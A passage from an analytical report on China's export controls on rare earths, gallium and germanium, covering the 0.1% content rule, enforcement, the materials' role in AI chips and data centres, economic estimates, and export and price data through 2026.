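JETRO's *中国におけるレアアース輸出管理の新たな動向* (2026), a guide that Japan's trade promotion agency commissioned from a law firm, says it is unclear how case-by-case review would have differed from ordinary review. An official who wanted to refuse an application subject to case-by-case review could have treated it as one that might raise military potential, because the largest chip factories make chips that end up in weapons as well as phones.

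The chip clause governs only how officials review licence applications and does not create a duty to apply. As Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* explains, case-by-case review concerns goods that already need a licence under the rules on content, technology or origin. Some commentators instead read the clause as a separate source of control. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said in an interview with Schneider and Ottinger (2025), in *EMERGENCY POD*, that it captured basically any use of Chinese rare earths to make a 14-nanometre chip.

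### Does the 0.1% test cover any product?

McGuire also took the content rule to cover any product, anywhere, with Chinese rare earths worth more than 0.1% of its value. Chen, writing for the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, read it the same way. Jones Day reads it as covering only the magnets and targets in the annex. The law firm Crowell & Moring gives both readings in one briefing. It first ties the 0.1% test to the listed items, then concludes that the package covers any product that directly or indirectly contains Chinese rare earths.

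The wording supports the limited reading. The rule applies to "Items listed in part 2 of Appendix 1 of this Notice", in CSET's translation, and the 0.1% is a share of those items' value. The content rule does not cover a product outside Part 2, no matter how much Chinese dysprosium it contains.

After listing three types of magnet, Part 2 adds "Parts, components, and modules that contain the abovementioned materials". This could include an electric motor or the moving stage that positions a wafer inside a machine. The section on sputtering targets has no similar line. The thin film that a target leaves on a chip is no longer a target, and the annex does not mention products that contain such films.

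The best argument for the broad reading comes from the second annex, a model notice that each seller would have had to give the next buyer. Under the notice, if a buyer builds the goods into something else, "any such item that can be used independently" would need a licence if its Chinese rare earth content exceeds 0.1% of its value. The notice doesn't repeat the limit to Part 2. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) therefore advises companies to test each independently usable item. A customer notice should not override the clause it implements, but it suggests that MOFCOM expected companies to keep checking well down the supply chain.

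In April 2025 MOFCOM excluded motors, speakers and headphones from Announcement 18's controls because they are deeply processed products, according to *China Issues FAQs Clarifying Control Scope of Rare Earth Dual-Use Items* (2025), from the publisher Shanghai Metals Market. It is unclear whether that exclusion would have carried over to the October rules, according to CISTEC's *中国によるレアアース関連貨物及び技術の輸出管理規制の強化について* (2025), a briefing from a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls. If it had not, a Chinese factory could have exported a motor with dysprosium magnets freely, while a Japanese factory making the same motor with Chinese dysprosium would have needed MOFCOM's permission.

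The 0.1% test covers listed magnets, parts and assemblies containing those magnets, and listed targets. It does not cover chips, and it is unclear whether it covers complete machines.

### Following a $200 magnet assembly

Suppose a Japanese company makes a $200 magnet assembly using $0.30 of Chinese dysprosium. The Chinese share is 0.15%, above the threshold. A Dutch toolmaker then builds 200 of the assemblies into a $5 million machine and sells it to a chip factory in South Korea. The table shows what would happen if Announcement 61 were in force, assuming that no other Chinese rare earths and no Chinese technology are involved.

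| Transaction | Chinese share of value | Chinese licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese refiner ships dysprosium to Japan | 100% | Yes, under Announcement 18, which applies today |
| Japanese company sells the assembly to a buyer in Japan | 0.15% | Probably not, but it must pass on the notice |
| Japanese company exports the assembly to the Dutch toolmaker | 0.15% | Yes |
| Toolmaker exports the finished machine to South Korea | 0.0012% | No |
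| Toolmaker sends one assembly to South Korea as a spare part | 0.15% | Yes |
| Chip factory exports its chips to the United States | No magnet | No |

It is uncertain whether the sale within Japan needs a licence, because the announcement requires one to "export". Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more* finds it unclear whether that includes a transfer inside one country. The notice requirement in the Chinese text mentions transfers separately from exports, so a transfer alone probably needs only the notice. CSET's translation of that requirement refers to transfers "within China", but the original has only "domestic", which CISTEC takes to mean the country where the goods were made.

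MOFCOM would review the application to export to the Netherlands case by case if the toolmaker's customers would use the machine to make chips at 14 nanometres or finer. It would in principle refuse the application if the toolmaker were on China's control list, or if a company on that list owned at least half of the toolmaker.

The finished machine falls below the 0.1% threshold because the listed Chinese materials make up so little of its total value. A single assembly contains 30 cents of these materials, which is 0.1% of $300, so a product containing one assembly falls below the threshold if it is worth more than $300. A $5 million machine would need $5,000 of listed Chinese materials to be covered, but this one contains only $60. An official could argue that each usable module inside the machine should be tested separately, but the notice more naturally refers to the item the buyer has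 made.

When a spare part ships on its own, the rest of the machine no longer dilutes its Chinese content. The toolmaker could deliver the machine without a licence from Beijing and then need one to replace a magnet in it. Sputtering targets would have caused the same problem more often, because factories use them up and have to reorder. Refusing a licence for a magnet or a target could stop a production line, even though the chips themselves were never under Chinese control.

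If the Japanese company had instead used a Chinese magnet-making process, the 0.1% threshold would not have applied, and the assembly would have needed a licence even if it contained no Chinese dysprosium. CISTEC thinks this requirement could also apply to later products containing the magnet. If the chip factory were in mainland China instead of South Korea, the toolmaker would not have needed a licence under Announcement 61 to send it spare parts, because the announcement covers only exports to places outside China. The Japanese company would still have needed one to export the assembly to the Netherlands.

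### The know-how behind the magnets

The technology rule depends on MOFCOM's Announcement 62, *商务部公告 2025 第 62 号 公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), which defines the controlled technology. It covers rare earth processes, their design drawings, process settings and simulation data, and the skills needed to assemble, adjust, repair and upgrade a production line. It exempts technology already in the public domain, basic research and the information needed for an ordinary patent application.

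The rules define "export" very broadly. It includes giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside China, and covers licensing, investment, exhibitions, teaching, joint research, consulting and employment. A Chinese engineer who took a job at a magnet plant in Texas could have needed a licence to do the work. A seller of uncontrolled goods, such as ordinary pumps, would also have needed one if it knew they were for a foreign rare earth plant.

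The announcement also bars Chinese citizens and companies from giving such plants substantial help without permission. Geopolitechs compares this to the limits on US citizens in the October 2022 US chip rule. China had already banned exports of the main separation and magnet-making processes in December 2023, so the larger changes were the controls on people and maintenance and the link to goods made abroad.

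These restrictions would have affected chipmaking slowly, by making it harder for anyone outside China to supply the magnets. MP Materials had help from Shenghe Resources, a Chinese state-owned company, when it developed its American mine in 2017, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. The researcher Baskaran, quoted in the same article, thinks Announcement 62 is meant to stop China's know-how from leaking abroad. MOFCOM's spokesman instead justified it by saying that foreigners had illegally obtained Chinese technology and used it to supply military customers, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025).

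### Could Beijing have enforced this abroad?

McGuire doubted that China could enforce the rule. If TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, ignored it, China could ask to inspect its factories, but he thought the request would not "go over too well". China could also threaten to shut TSMC's products out of its market, but he called that an empty threat because China needs them. In the same interview, the historian Chris Miller added that chipmaking uses very small volumes of these materials, which companies might buy secretly or already hold in stock.

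Both arguments concern the end of the supply chain, where China's position is weakest. The Japanese magnet maker in the example is much more exposed because it needs new dysprosium regularly, and every shipment requires a licence under Announcement 18. MOFCOM can enforce the rules by delaying the next licence, or by asking for the company's customer list before granting it, without having to inspect a factory in Osaka or win a case in a Japanese court.

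China has already used this kind of pressure. According to South Korean press reports cited by Geopolitechs, after the April 2025 controls Chinese officials wrote to South Korean makers of batteries, displays, transformers and other goods, telling them to stop selling equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military and its contractors, and warning of penalties. The reports don't show how many companies obeyed. China also still claims the power to regulate sales abroad, even though it suspended Announcement 61, because the military clause of Announcement 46 remains in force (Pillsbury, *China suspends export controls*) and binds foreign resellers too.

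Beijing was also collecting more of the information it would need. In June 2025 China's customs service set out how its officers question exporters of dual-use goods. CISTEC's *中国の両用品目輸出管理における最近の動向* (2025) describes this procedure, a new tracking system for rare earth products, and demands for confidential company data. Announcement 61 would have created records outside China too, by requiring each seller to declare the Chinese share to the next.

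Enforcement would have depended on honest paperwork, and the incentive to be honest weakens with each sale. A magnet maker that lies risks losing its supply of dysprosium. A toolmaker buys nothing directly from Chinese refiners, so it has less to lose, and MOFCOM would probably never learn that it had sent an undeclared spare part to South Korea. Enforcement would most likely have been strict for magnet and target makers, patchy for toolmakers and almost nonexistent for chip factories. That might have been enough for Beijing, because a magnet maker afraid of losing its supply would have refused risky customers on China's behalf.

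### Planning around a suspended rule

Before January 2027, companies need to find out what is in their products. JETRO's guide advises Japanese companies to trace the type and origin of the rare earths in their goods now, including goods bought from third countries, and to check whether any supplier uses Chinese technology. The guide also warns that MOFCOM has not explained how to calculate the 0.1%, and may never do so, so companies have to collect data before they know which data will count.

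The result of the calculation can also change with prices, because the threshold is a share of value. An assembly worth $200 with $0.16 of Chinese dysprosium is at 0.08% and needs no licence under the content rule. If the price of dysprosium rises by a quarter and the price of the assembly stays the same, the same product reaches the 0.1% threshold. Chinese export controls can cause such a price rise.

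Large toolmakers took the rule seriously from the start. Geopolitechs cites an unnamed person familiar with ASML who said the company was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives. A toolmaker in that position may store more spare parts in its customers' countries in case the rule returns, or allow time for a Chinese licence when it sets delivery dates.

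It may also buy its magnets elsewhere. Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls* describes the suspension as a brief window to rethink sourcing. The Japanese company in the example could take a $200 product out of the content rule by replacing thirty cents' worth of dysprosium, if a supplier outside China had any to sell. Even if the replacement cost three times as much, it would add only sixty cents to the price of each assembly.

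## What do AI chips and data centres need these materials for?

An AI processor is mostly silicon, with copper wiring and very thin films of other elements. It contains little of the materials that China restricts. Those materials matter more in the equipment around the processor, such as lasers, power supplies and optical cables, and in the machines used in chip factories. A cut-off would therefore affect AI hardware indirectly, and would affect some parts of the supply chain much sooner than others.

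### Gallium

Gallium comes mainly from aluminium refineries. Schnebele puts the average gallium content of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at 50 parts per million, or about 50 grams per tonne. Refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda, and a little gallium dissolves with it. A refinery with the right equipment can then pass the liquid over a resin that captures the gallium, a method called ion exchange. This produces low-purity metal, which specialised plants refine further before chipmakers can use it.

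Data centres need gallium in two compounds. One is gallium arsenide, which manufacturers use to make small lasers because it emits light efficiently and silicon does not. Servers that train an AI model together exchange data over optical fibre, and a module called a transceiver at each end of the link converts between electrical signals and light. Gallium arsenide lasers mainly serve short links. Longer links tend to use indium phosphide, which Schnebele lists as a substitute for gallium arsenide in some infrared lasers. A buyer who switched might still need a Chinese licence, because China has required licences for certain indium items since February 2025.

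The other compound, gallium nitride, goes into power supplies. Electricity enters a server rack at a far higher voltage than a processor can take, and converters step it down by switching the current on and off very quickly. According to USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), gallium nitride devices switch faster than silicon ones and withstand higher voltages. Hart and Funaiole's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* reports that data centres use them widely. Silicon converters also work but waste more electricity as heat, so a gallium nitride shortage would raise running costs without reducing what the processors can do.

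The AI processors in high-performance computers are made of silicon, although these computers also use integrated circuits made from gallium compounds. Such circuits, which are also used in defence equipment and telecommunications, account for 73% of American gallium consumption, according to Schnebele.

### Germanium

Zinc smelters recover germanium from the residues of processed ore, and some producers extract it from coal ash. According to Tolcin, the largest American use of germanium is fibre optics, followed by infrared optics, semiconductors and solar cells, and then radiation detectors. Infrared lenses are very important to armies but have little relevance to AI.

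In an optical fibre, light travels through a thin glass core surrounded by a second layer of glass. Germanium dioxide keeps the light from leaking out by raising the core's refractive index, a measure of how strongly a material bends light. According to the IEA, germanium has few substitutes in high-performance fibre.

Chipmakers also use a gas called germane to deposit layers of silicon-germanium. In many advanced transistors, these layers strain the neighbouring silicon so that current flows more easily, so AI processors do contain germanium, though very little. A film of pure germanium 50 nanometres thick, covering a 300-millimetre wafer, would weigh about 19 milligrams and cost about eight cents at the average 2025 price that Tolcin gives. Chipmakers could therefore afford almost any price for germanium, but doing without it would be hard because they would have to redesign the transistor.

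### Rare earths

Rare earths occur mixed together in their ores, and their chemical similarity makes them hard to separate. Refineries mostly use solvent extraction. They dissolve the concentrated ore in acid, stir the solution with an organic liquid that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others, let the two liquids settle into layers, and repeat the stirring and settling. If each round doubled the ratio of one element to its neighbour, ten rounds would raise the ratio about a thousandfold. A plant that produces many elements at high purity needs hundreds of tanks. Other plants then turn the separated oxides into metal, alloy powder and magnets.

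Magnets make up about 95% of rare earth consumption by value, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The main type contains neodymium, praseodymium, iron and boron, often with some dysprosium or terbium so that it keeps its strength when hot. Chipmaking tools use magnets to position wafers and drive vacuum pumps. Data centres use them in hard drives and in the motors of fans and cooling pumps.

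China left neodymium and praseodymium out of its rare earth controls of April and October 2025. Under the April rules, a magnet without dysprosium, terbium or samarium needs no licence. Fans and hard drives run cooler than car motors, so they can often use such magnets. Flash drives, which store much of the data kept close to AI processors, don't need magnets.

Yttrium is harder to avoid. Factories etch circuits with a plasma of reactive gases, which also attacks the walls of the etching chamber. A coating of yttrium oxide slows the damage and reduces the number of particles that flake off and spoil the wafers. The coating wears, so factories must keep replacing or recoating parts. Johnston (2026), in *Yttrium*, finds that substitutes are generally much less effective and that nearly all American imports of yttrium metal and compounds come from material processed in China.

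Cerium gives Beijing much less leverage. Factories use cerium oxide slurry to polish some layers of a wafer flat, but China has not put cerium on its control lists. Cerium is one of the most abundant rare earths, and its oxide cost $1.71 a kilogram in 2025, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026).

Logic chips are also less exposed through sputtering targets than the October 2025 rules might suggest. Their metal films are mostly copper, tantalum, titanium and similar metals. Rare earth targets are used for more specialised products, such as the scandium-containing radio filters in phones.

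### Why refining is the bottleneck

An aluminium company decides how much bauxite to process based on the price of aluminium. Gallium brings in too little money to change that decision. A higher gallium price can lead more refineries to install recovery equipment, but that takes time. USGS estimated that a 10% price rise increases supply by only about 4% for gallium and 7% for germanium in the short run.

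By-product supply can also fall for reasons unrelated to the by-product. A Tennessee mine whose zinc ore contained germanium suspended operations in November 2023, three months after China began licensing germanium exports, and Tolcin records that it has remained shut. Smelters more widely are now under financial pressure, and if a zinc smelter closes, any germanium production there stops too. The fees that mining companies pay smelters to process zinc have turned negative, according to the IEA, and the benchmark copper fee for 2026 is zero.

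To get more dysprosium, rare earth refiners also have to separate more cerium and lanthanum, which are abundant and hard to sell at a good price.

None of this is due to a lack of ore. Schnebele estimates that the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, over a thousand years of output at the 2025 rate. The United States mined about 13% of the world's rare earths in 2025, according to Johnston's figures. Yet *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) found no American company with sustained commercial production of separated heavy rare earths, and all recorded American imports of terbium compounds and metal from 2021 to 2024 came from China.

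China's share rises from mine to magnet, as the table shows for the four main magnet elements: neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium.

| Product | China's share | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% (2025) | World output of primary, low-purity metal, without recycling | Schnebele |
| All rare earths, mined | 69% (2025) | China's production quota against estimated world mine output, by weight | Johnston |
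| Magnet rare earths, mined | 60% (2024) | World mine output of the four elements | IEA |
| Magnet rare earths, refined | 91% (2024) | World refined output of the four elements | IEA |
| Sintered permanent magnets | 94% (2024) | World output of finished magnets | IEA |

The 69% figure is probably too low, because the quota leaves out undocumented mining. The 99% figure overstates China's share of the gallium that manufacturers use, since recyclers in Germany, Japan and elsewhere also recover it from factory scrap. But Hart and Funaiole point out that most of this scrap began as Chinese metal.

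There is no reliable current figure for China's share of germanium supply. CSIS's *Critical Minerals and the U.S.-China Chip War* (2023) put China's share of raw production at 67%. Business Standard (2025) cites a report that puts its share of refining capacity above 75%. Capacity is what plants could produce rather than what they did produce, so the two figures do not show that China's share has grown.

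Schnebele's figures imply that the world's gallium plants could make almost twice as much as they do, and that 94% of this capacity is in China. Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan and other countries that have stopped primary production may still have plants able to make about 100 tonnes a year. That is five times what American manufacturers use, but it is unclear how quickly the plants could restart. Refining gallium to the highest purity is a further obstacle, since the IEA finds that it depends on only one or two specialised equipment suppliers.

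### Running chips, making chips and building data centres

China could not switch off a working data centre by withholding these materials, because running processors do not consume them. Operators need the materials only in spare parts, such as transceivers, fans, drives and power supplies, and can take some of those parts from older machines. A cut-off would probably take a year or more to have a noticeable effect, as failures accumulated. This estimate and those below are rough because they are based on how companies use the parts, not on measured cases in AI hardware.

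Making new chips is more exposed because factories use up supplies every day. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan and South Korea. If China's suspended ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States returned, Taiwanese and South Korean factories could still buy both metals under ordinary licences. The April 2025 controls matter more to these factories because they cover yttrium and apply to every destination.

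A factory that could get no germane gas or yttrium-coated parts would probably lose output within months. A closer estimate is difficult because chipmakers rarely publish their stocks of either. The quantities are small, so a reserve that lasts longer would not cost much, and a factory can have some worn parts recoated while supplies of yttrium oxide last. A magnet shortage, by contrast, would delay new machines, and therefore the expansion of chip production, well before it stopped machines that already have their magnets.

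American makers of gallium devices have stocks that would last less time. Schnebele puts them at 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, against annual consumption of 19,000 kilograms. That is about nine weeks' supply, although wafers and finished devices in warehouses would extend it. The United Nations University, citing a 2023 Reuters report, says the US defence stockpile held germanium but no gallium. These companies' low stocks matter less to AI than they might seem to, because most data-centre transceivers are made in Asia. Chinese companies own many of the factories there, so Beijing could restrict the transceivers without controlling any metal.

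Building and powering data centres involves the widest range of materials, and a cut-off would start to delay projects within months, as suppliers ran down their stocks. Every new site needs optical fibre, which contains germanium. Long-distance lines between sites also need amplifiers that contain erbium, one of the five rare earths in the October 2025 package that China later suspended. Germany supplied about half of American erbium imports from 2021 to 2024, but Johnston notes that German producers used material made elsewhere.

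Some data centres also depend on yttrium and scandium for their power supply, because their developers install gas turbines or fuel cells when they cannot get a grid connection quickly enough. Turbines need yttrium coatings to survive high temperatures (*Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage*). Solid oxide fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, are one of the two principal uses of scandium (Johnston, *Scandium*, 2026). World consumption of scandium oxide is only about 60 tonnes a year, so a few large orders could strain supply.

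These shortages would be more likely to slow construction than stop it. A developer can use silicon converters, wait for a grid connection or accept a less efficient generator. Transformers and power cables, which often delay projects today, depend on copper and steel, not the minerals in this dispute. Fibre is the hardest item to replace, but the germanium it contains also comes from Canada and Belgium, and stocks outside China could cover a partial cut-off.

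### What the economic estimates measure

USGS modelled a complete, year-long stop to China's net exports of gallium and germanium. Its economists first removed those exports from the rest of the world's supply, 159 tonnes of gallium and 35 tonnes of germanium in 2022, and subtracted whatever inventories could replace. They then calculated the price at which buyers would want only what remained. For gallium they estimated a demand elasticity of −0.53, which gives this relation:

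new quantity ÷ old quantity = (new price ÷ old price)^−0.53

At 2.58 times the old price, buyers outside China would use 39.5% less gallium. Germanium's price would rise by 26%, and the quantity used would fall by only 5.5%. Other countries produce more germanium than gallium, and their germanium inventories could offset the loss of up to 58% of China's exports.

The economists assumed that supply would shrink by the same proportion in the United States as elsewhere outside China. They entered the shortage into a table of purchases among about 400 American industries, then used a computer to find the pattern of output closest to the original that needed no more metal than was left. They estimated the share of each industry's output that contains gallium or germanium, and counted only cuts within that share as saving metal. Earlier models had treated an industry's whole output as dependent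 on the metal.

| Metal withheld for a year | Loss of US GDP | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01 billion to $1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion |

The gallium loss is about 0.013% of American GDP, and nearly half of it falls on the semiconductor industry. Relative to their size, makers of photocopiers, toys and light bulbs would suffer more than computer makers.

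The model's most serious gap for AI is that it leaves out imported devices. A shortage that stopped a factory in Asia from making transceivers would affect American data centres but would not change the estimate. The data also come from 2021 and 2022, before the present boom in data-centre construction. However, the model assumes that customers cannot switch between products, and switching, for example from fibre to wireless links, would reduce the loss.

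The IEA's much larger figure of $6.5 trillion is for rare earths. It is the annual value of production outside China that would be at risk if Beijing fully enforced its October 2025 controls. Cars account for over $3 trillion, and the United States and Europe each face potential direct losses of over $1.5 trillion. According to NAM's *Study*, a summary from the American manufacturers' association, cars, other transport and electronics make up almost 85% of the total. The IEA lists data centres among the other vulnerable sectors but gives no figure for them.

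The $6.5 trillion figure is not comparable with the USGS result, because it counts the worldwide sales value of finished products, whereas USGS estimated the fall in one country's GDP after inventories and spare capacity had reduced the loss. The figure also includes all downstream production, as though a licensing system could halt all of it. The October rules would have let many exporters obtain licences, and the IEA describes them as covering any foreign-made parts with Chinese rare earths, a broader reading than the annex supports. The figure is better understood as a measure of how much production relies on these magnets than as a forecast. SUERF's *Rare earths, hard choices*, from a European network of economists, notes that few studies of rare earth controls exist and that most miss wider effects such as inflation.

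Both estimates far exceed the value of the materials. American manufacturers used 19,700 kilograms of gallium in 2022, worth about $8.5 million at the average import price, so the modelled loss is about 360 times the value of the metal. The losses are so large because a missing part can prevent the sale of the whole product. Rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car. The IEA calculates that a car would cost only 0.1% more if rare earth prices tripled, but the manufacturer could not finish the car without the magnets. In the USGS model, higher prices cause only 6.1% of the gallium loss, and reduced output causes the rest.

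AI companies can cope well with a shortage that only raises prices. The gallium in a transceiver costs so little that a data-centre builder could pay ten times the usual price for it with little effect on total costs, while a maker of cheap lamps would have to stop buying. Being able to pay more helps much less when Chinese officials refuse a licence for exports to a particular country or company, although buyers may still find an intermediary willing to supply them.

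Because these markets are small, stockpiling is also cheap. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of exposed magnet rare earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net cost of around $200 million a year. A year of American gallium consumption would have cost about $11 million at the average 2025 import price. Hart and Funaiole warn that governments gain less from stockpiling once a shortage has begun, because large purchases then push the price up further.

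## What did the restrictions do to supply, and how soon can it be replaced?

China has restricted some materials and some buyers much more than others, but it has never imposed the complete, year-long stop that the USGS modelled. Magnet exports collapsed for two months in 2025 and then recovered to record levels, while exports of gallium, germanium and yttrium fell and have mostly stayed low. The shortages stopped some car production in 2025 and some protective coating production in 2026. As of late November 2026, there is no documented loss of AI chip output.

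### Exports before and after each measure

According to Tolcin, China's exports of germanium metal in the first nine months of the year fell by about half between 2023 and 2024, after licensing began, and by another 60% in 2025, after China banned sales to the United States. The 2023 figure may be unusually high, since buyers had a month's notice of the licences and good reason to stock up. The ban alone does not explain the second fall, because exports fell by 11 tonnes in nine months and American buyers had been taking only about 9 tonnes of Chinese germanium metal a year.

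Gallium exports fell even further. Hart and Funaiole found that China exported 94% less unwrought gallium in 2025 than in 2024. The monthly figures are erratic. China exported 5,350 kilograms in March 2026 and 3 kilograms in April, according to *Ingen export av Ga och Ge i april*, an article on the Swedish electronics news site etn.se. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that China sent 6,000 kilograms to Japan in May and none to any other country. Exports clearly fell in 2025, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The etn.se article also gives 4,777 kilograms for April 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a 94% fall over the whole year unless the two sources count different products.

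After Announcement 18 introduced licences for some magnets in April 2025, world magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year earlier, according to Keen and Georges (2026) in *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026*. The slump forced some carmakers to halt part of their production, according to TRT World's *China streamlines rare earth export licences*. Ford stopped its Explorer plant in Chicago for about a week in May, and Suzuki halted production of its Swift in Japan. Exports recovered over the summer, after China reached trade deals with the United States and the European Union, and rose to 6,146 tonnes by August (Telegraph India's *China’s rare earth magnet exports dip 6.1% in September amid tighter export* (2025)).

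China's magnet exports set a record in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs even as it turns the export*, 2026), but American buyers received about a fifth less per month than in 2024 (The Business Times, *China rare earth magnet exports to US drop before Xi-Trump meet*, 2026). These figures leave out magnets inside assembled products (Bloomberg, *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce*, 2026), so they may understate how many Chinese magnets American companies are getting.

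The separated heavy rare earths have not recovered in the same way. In the eight months after Announcement 18, China sent the United States 5% as much yttrium as in the eight months before, according to Reuters' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce*. The truce helped only partly. Since then, shipments to the United States of all the compounds and metals that Announcement 18 fully covers have averaged a quarter of their earlier level, according to figures from the fund manager Sprott cited in finanzen.at's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026).

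| Chinese exports | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanium metal, all countries | 36,656 kg (Jan–Sept 2023) | 18,787 kg (Jan–Sept 2024); 7,520 kg (Jan–Sept 2025) | Tolcin |
| Magnets, all countries | about 4,820 t (May 2024) | 1,239 t (May 2025); 5,952 t (Dec 2025) | Keen and Georges |
| Magnets to the US | 621 t a month (2024) | 504 t a month (Jan–Aug 2026) | The Business Times |
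| Controlled rare earth compounds and metals to the US | 76.8 t a month (June 2024–March 2025) | 19.3 t a month (Nov 2025–Sept 2026) | finanzen.at |
| Yttrium products to the US | 333 t (eight months before the April 2025 controls) | 17 t (eight months after) | Reuters |

Japan's experience shows that the effect of the controls depends heavily on how Chinese officials apply them. Announcement 18 covered Japan from the start, yet Japanese buyers still received 887 tonnes of yttrium from China in the first nine months of 2025. In January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan. Japanese buyers received 18 tonnes in the first nine months of that year, according to 世界新聞網's *中對日本的釔出口大跌98% 日企憂庫存耗盡影響供應鏈*, which relays a report by the Japanese agency Kyodo. China's total exports of yttrium oxide fell by only 26%, to 934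 tonnes, so shipments to all other countries combined rose by about 540 tonnes. The cut to Japan came from a dispute over Taiwan and had little to do with chip controls.

### The gap between Chinese and foreign prices

Export restrictions should make a material cheaper at home than abroad, and yttrium is an extreme example. *The world is running out of yttrium* (Jacobs) reports that yttrium oxide in Europe had reached $270 a kilogram by late 2025, up 4,400% since January, which implies a starting price of about $6. In November 2026 it cost about $1,150 in Europe and $9 in China, a 125-fold difference, whereas there was barely a gap before the controls (Kern (2026), *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*).

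| Oxide | Outside China, per kg | In China, per kg | Ratio | Does China license it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | $1,150 (Europe, Nov 2026) | $9 | about 125 | Yes |
| Dysprosium | $4,875 (Europe, Nov 2026) | about $220 | about 22 | Yes |
| Terbium | $10,500 (Europe, Nov 2026) | $944 | about 11 | Yes |
| Neodymium-praseodymium | $108–122 (Rotterdam, autumn 2026) | $115–127 (export price) | about 1 | No |

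The last row, from SMM's *Prices outside China remained stable this week, with the US-Brazil supply chain*, covers neodymium-praseodymium oxide, which China has not restricted. The two elements come from many of the same mines and refineries as those in the other rows, but the oxide costs about the same in Rotterdam as at a Chinese port. So the licences, rather than freight costs or general nervousness about China, account for most of the price gap in the other rows.

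American policy has also helped push up prices. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon may not buy rare earth magnets containing material mined, refined or processed in China. According to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026), American buyers bid up dysprosium and terbium ahead of that date. European buyers were paying 6.8 times the Chinese price for dysprosium at the end of June and 16.3 times by the end of September, although China had not changed its published rules.

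The quoted prices also come from very thinly traded markets. An analyst at Argus, the price agency behind the yttrium figures, warns in Kern's article that nobody knows how much is in storage and that a trader may suddenly find 100 tonnes in a warehouse. The $1,150 price better reflects what a desperate buyer pays than what a coating company with a long-term contract pays on average.

Gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, according to Hart and Funaiole. By November it cost 12 times as much as in China, Wang (2026) reports in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha. The price of germanium metal in Europe rose from $3,150 to $5,380 between January and October 2025.

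Most of this does not show up in overall export figures, because the restricted elements are such a small part of the tonnage that a near-total stop in one of them hardly changes the total. China exported 8.7% less rare earth material by weight in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier but earned 46.4% more from it, according to ANI's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026).

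### Have chipmakers run short?

Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials company, makes yttrium products that protect the inside of chipmaking equipment. In April 2026 it opened a sales office in the Chinese city of Shenyang, planning to buy yttrium in China, process it in Japan and sell it to customers there. In August its president said that the company had no yttrium to spare for Chinese customers, and Wang reports that the office may close. China's restrictions on Japan have therefore also reduced supplies to China's own chip industry.

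In North America, two coating companies temporarily paused production in early 2026 because they could not get yttrium, and a third company stopped selling products containing yttrium oxide, according to Reuters. One of the two turned away smaller and overseas customers to keep supplying larger ones, including makers of jet engines. Reuters reported at the time that the shortages had not yet reduced the output of engines or chips.

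Scandium is even scarcer. American chipmakers told Washington that China was delaying their licences. Many had bought scandium through suppliers in third countries, but applications for Chinese licences must name the final user. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Reuters that stocks would last months rather than years and that production of new 5G chips was at risk. These chips are radio components for phones and base stations, not AI processors. An American official suspected that China was singling out the chip industry, though aerospace companies were also waiting for licences.

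No chipmaker is known to have lost output of AI processors for lack of yttrium, scandium, gallium or germanium. The memory maker Kioxia said in November 2026 that its production was unaffected for the time being. An unnamed chip executive was among those who gave warnings, rating the severity of the yttrium shortage at nine out of ten in late 2025, but no shutdowns followed. In the same article by Jacobs, Richard Thurston, who runs Great Lakes Semiconductor, forecast only longer delivery times and higher costs.

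The absence of reported losses is only moderately reassuring. Suppliers serve their largest customers first, and a shortage doesn't show until stocks run out. A large Japanese maker of electronic components told Kyodo that it was using up its stocks. According to UDN, the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Japan had only months of yttrium left. The Japanese government denied this, but it keeps its reserves secret.

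Company filings are weak evidence of disruption, because listed companies have legal reasons to disclose distant risks. Reuters' *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* counted nearly 200 filings in May and June 2026 that mentioned rare earths. In more than two-thirds of them, companies said the controls were hurting business or might do so, but two companies that Reuters questioned, Citizen Watch and Omron, reported no significant effect on production.

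### Metal through third countries

American manufacturers used slightly more gallium in 2025 than in 2024, even though China banned sales to them for most of 2025. Schnebele estimates that imports of gallium metal more than doubled, from 11 to 25 tonnes. Yet after March, the only direct shipment from China was about 3 kilograms in July.

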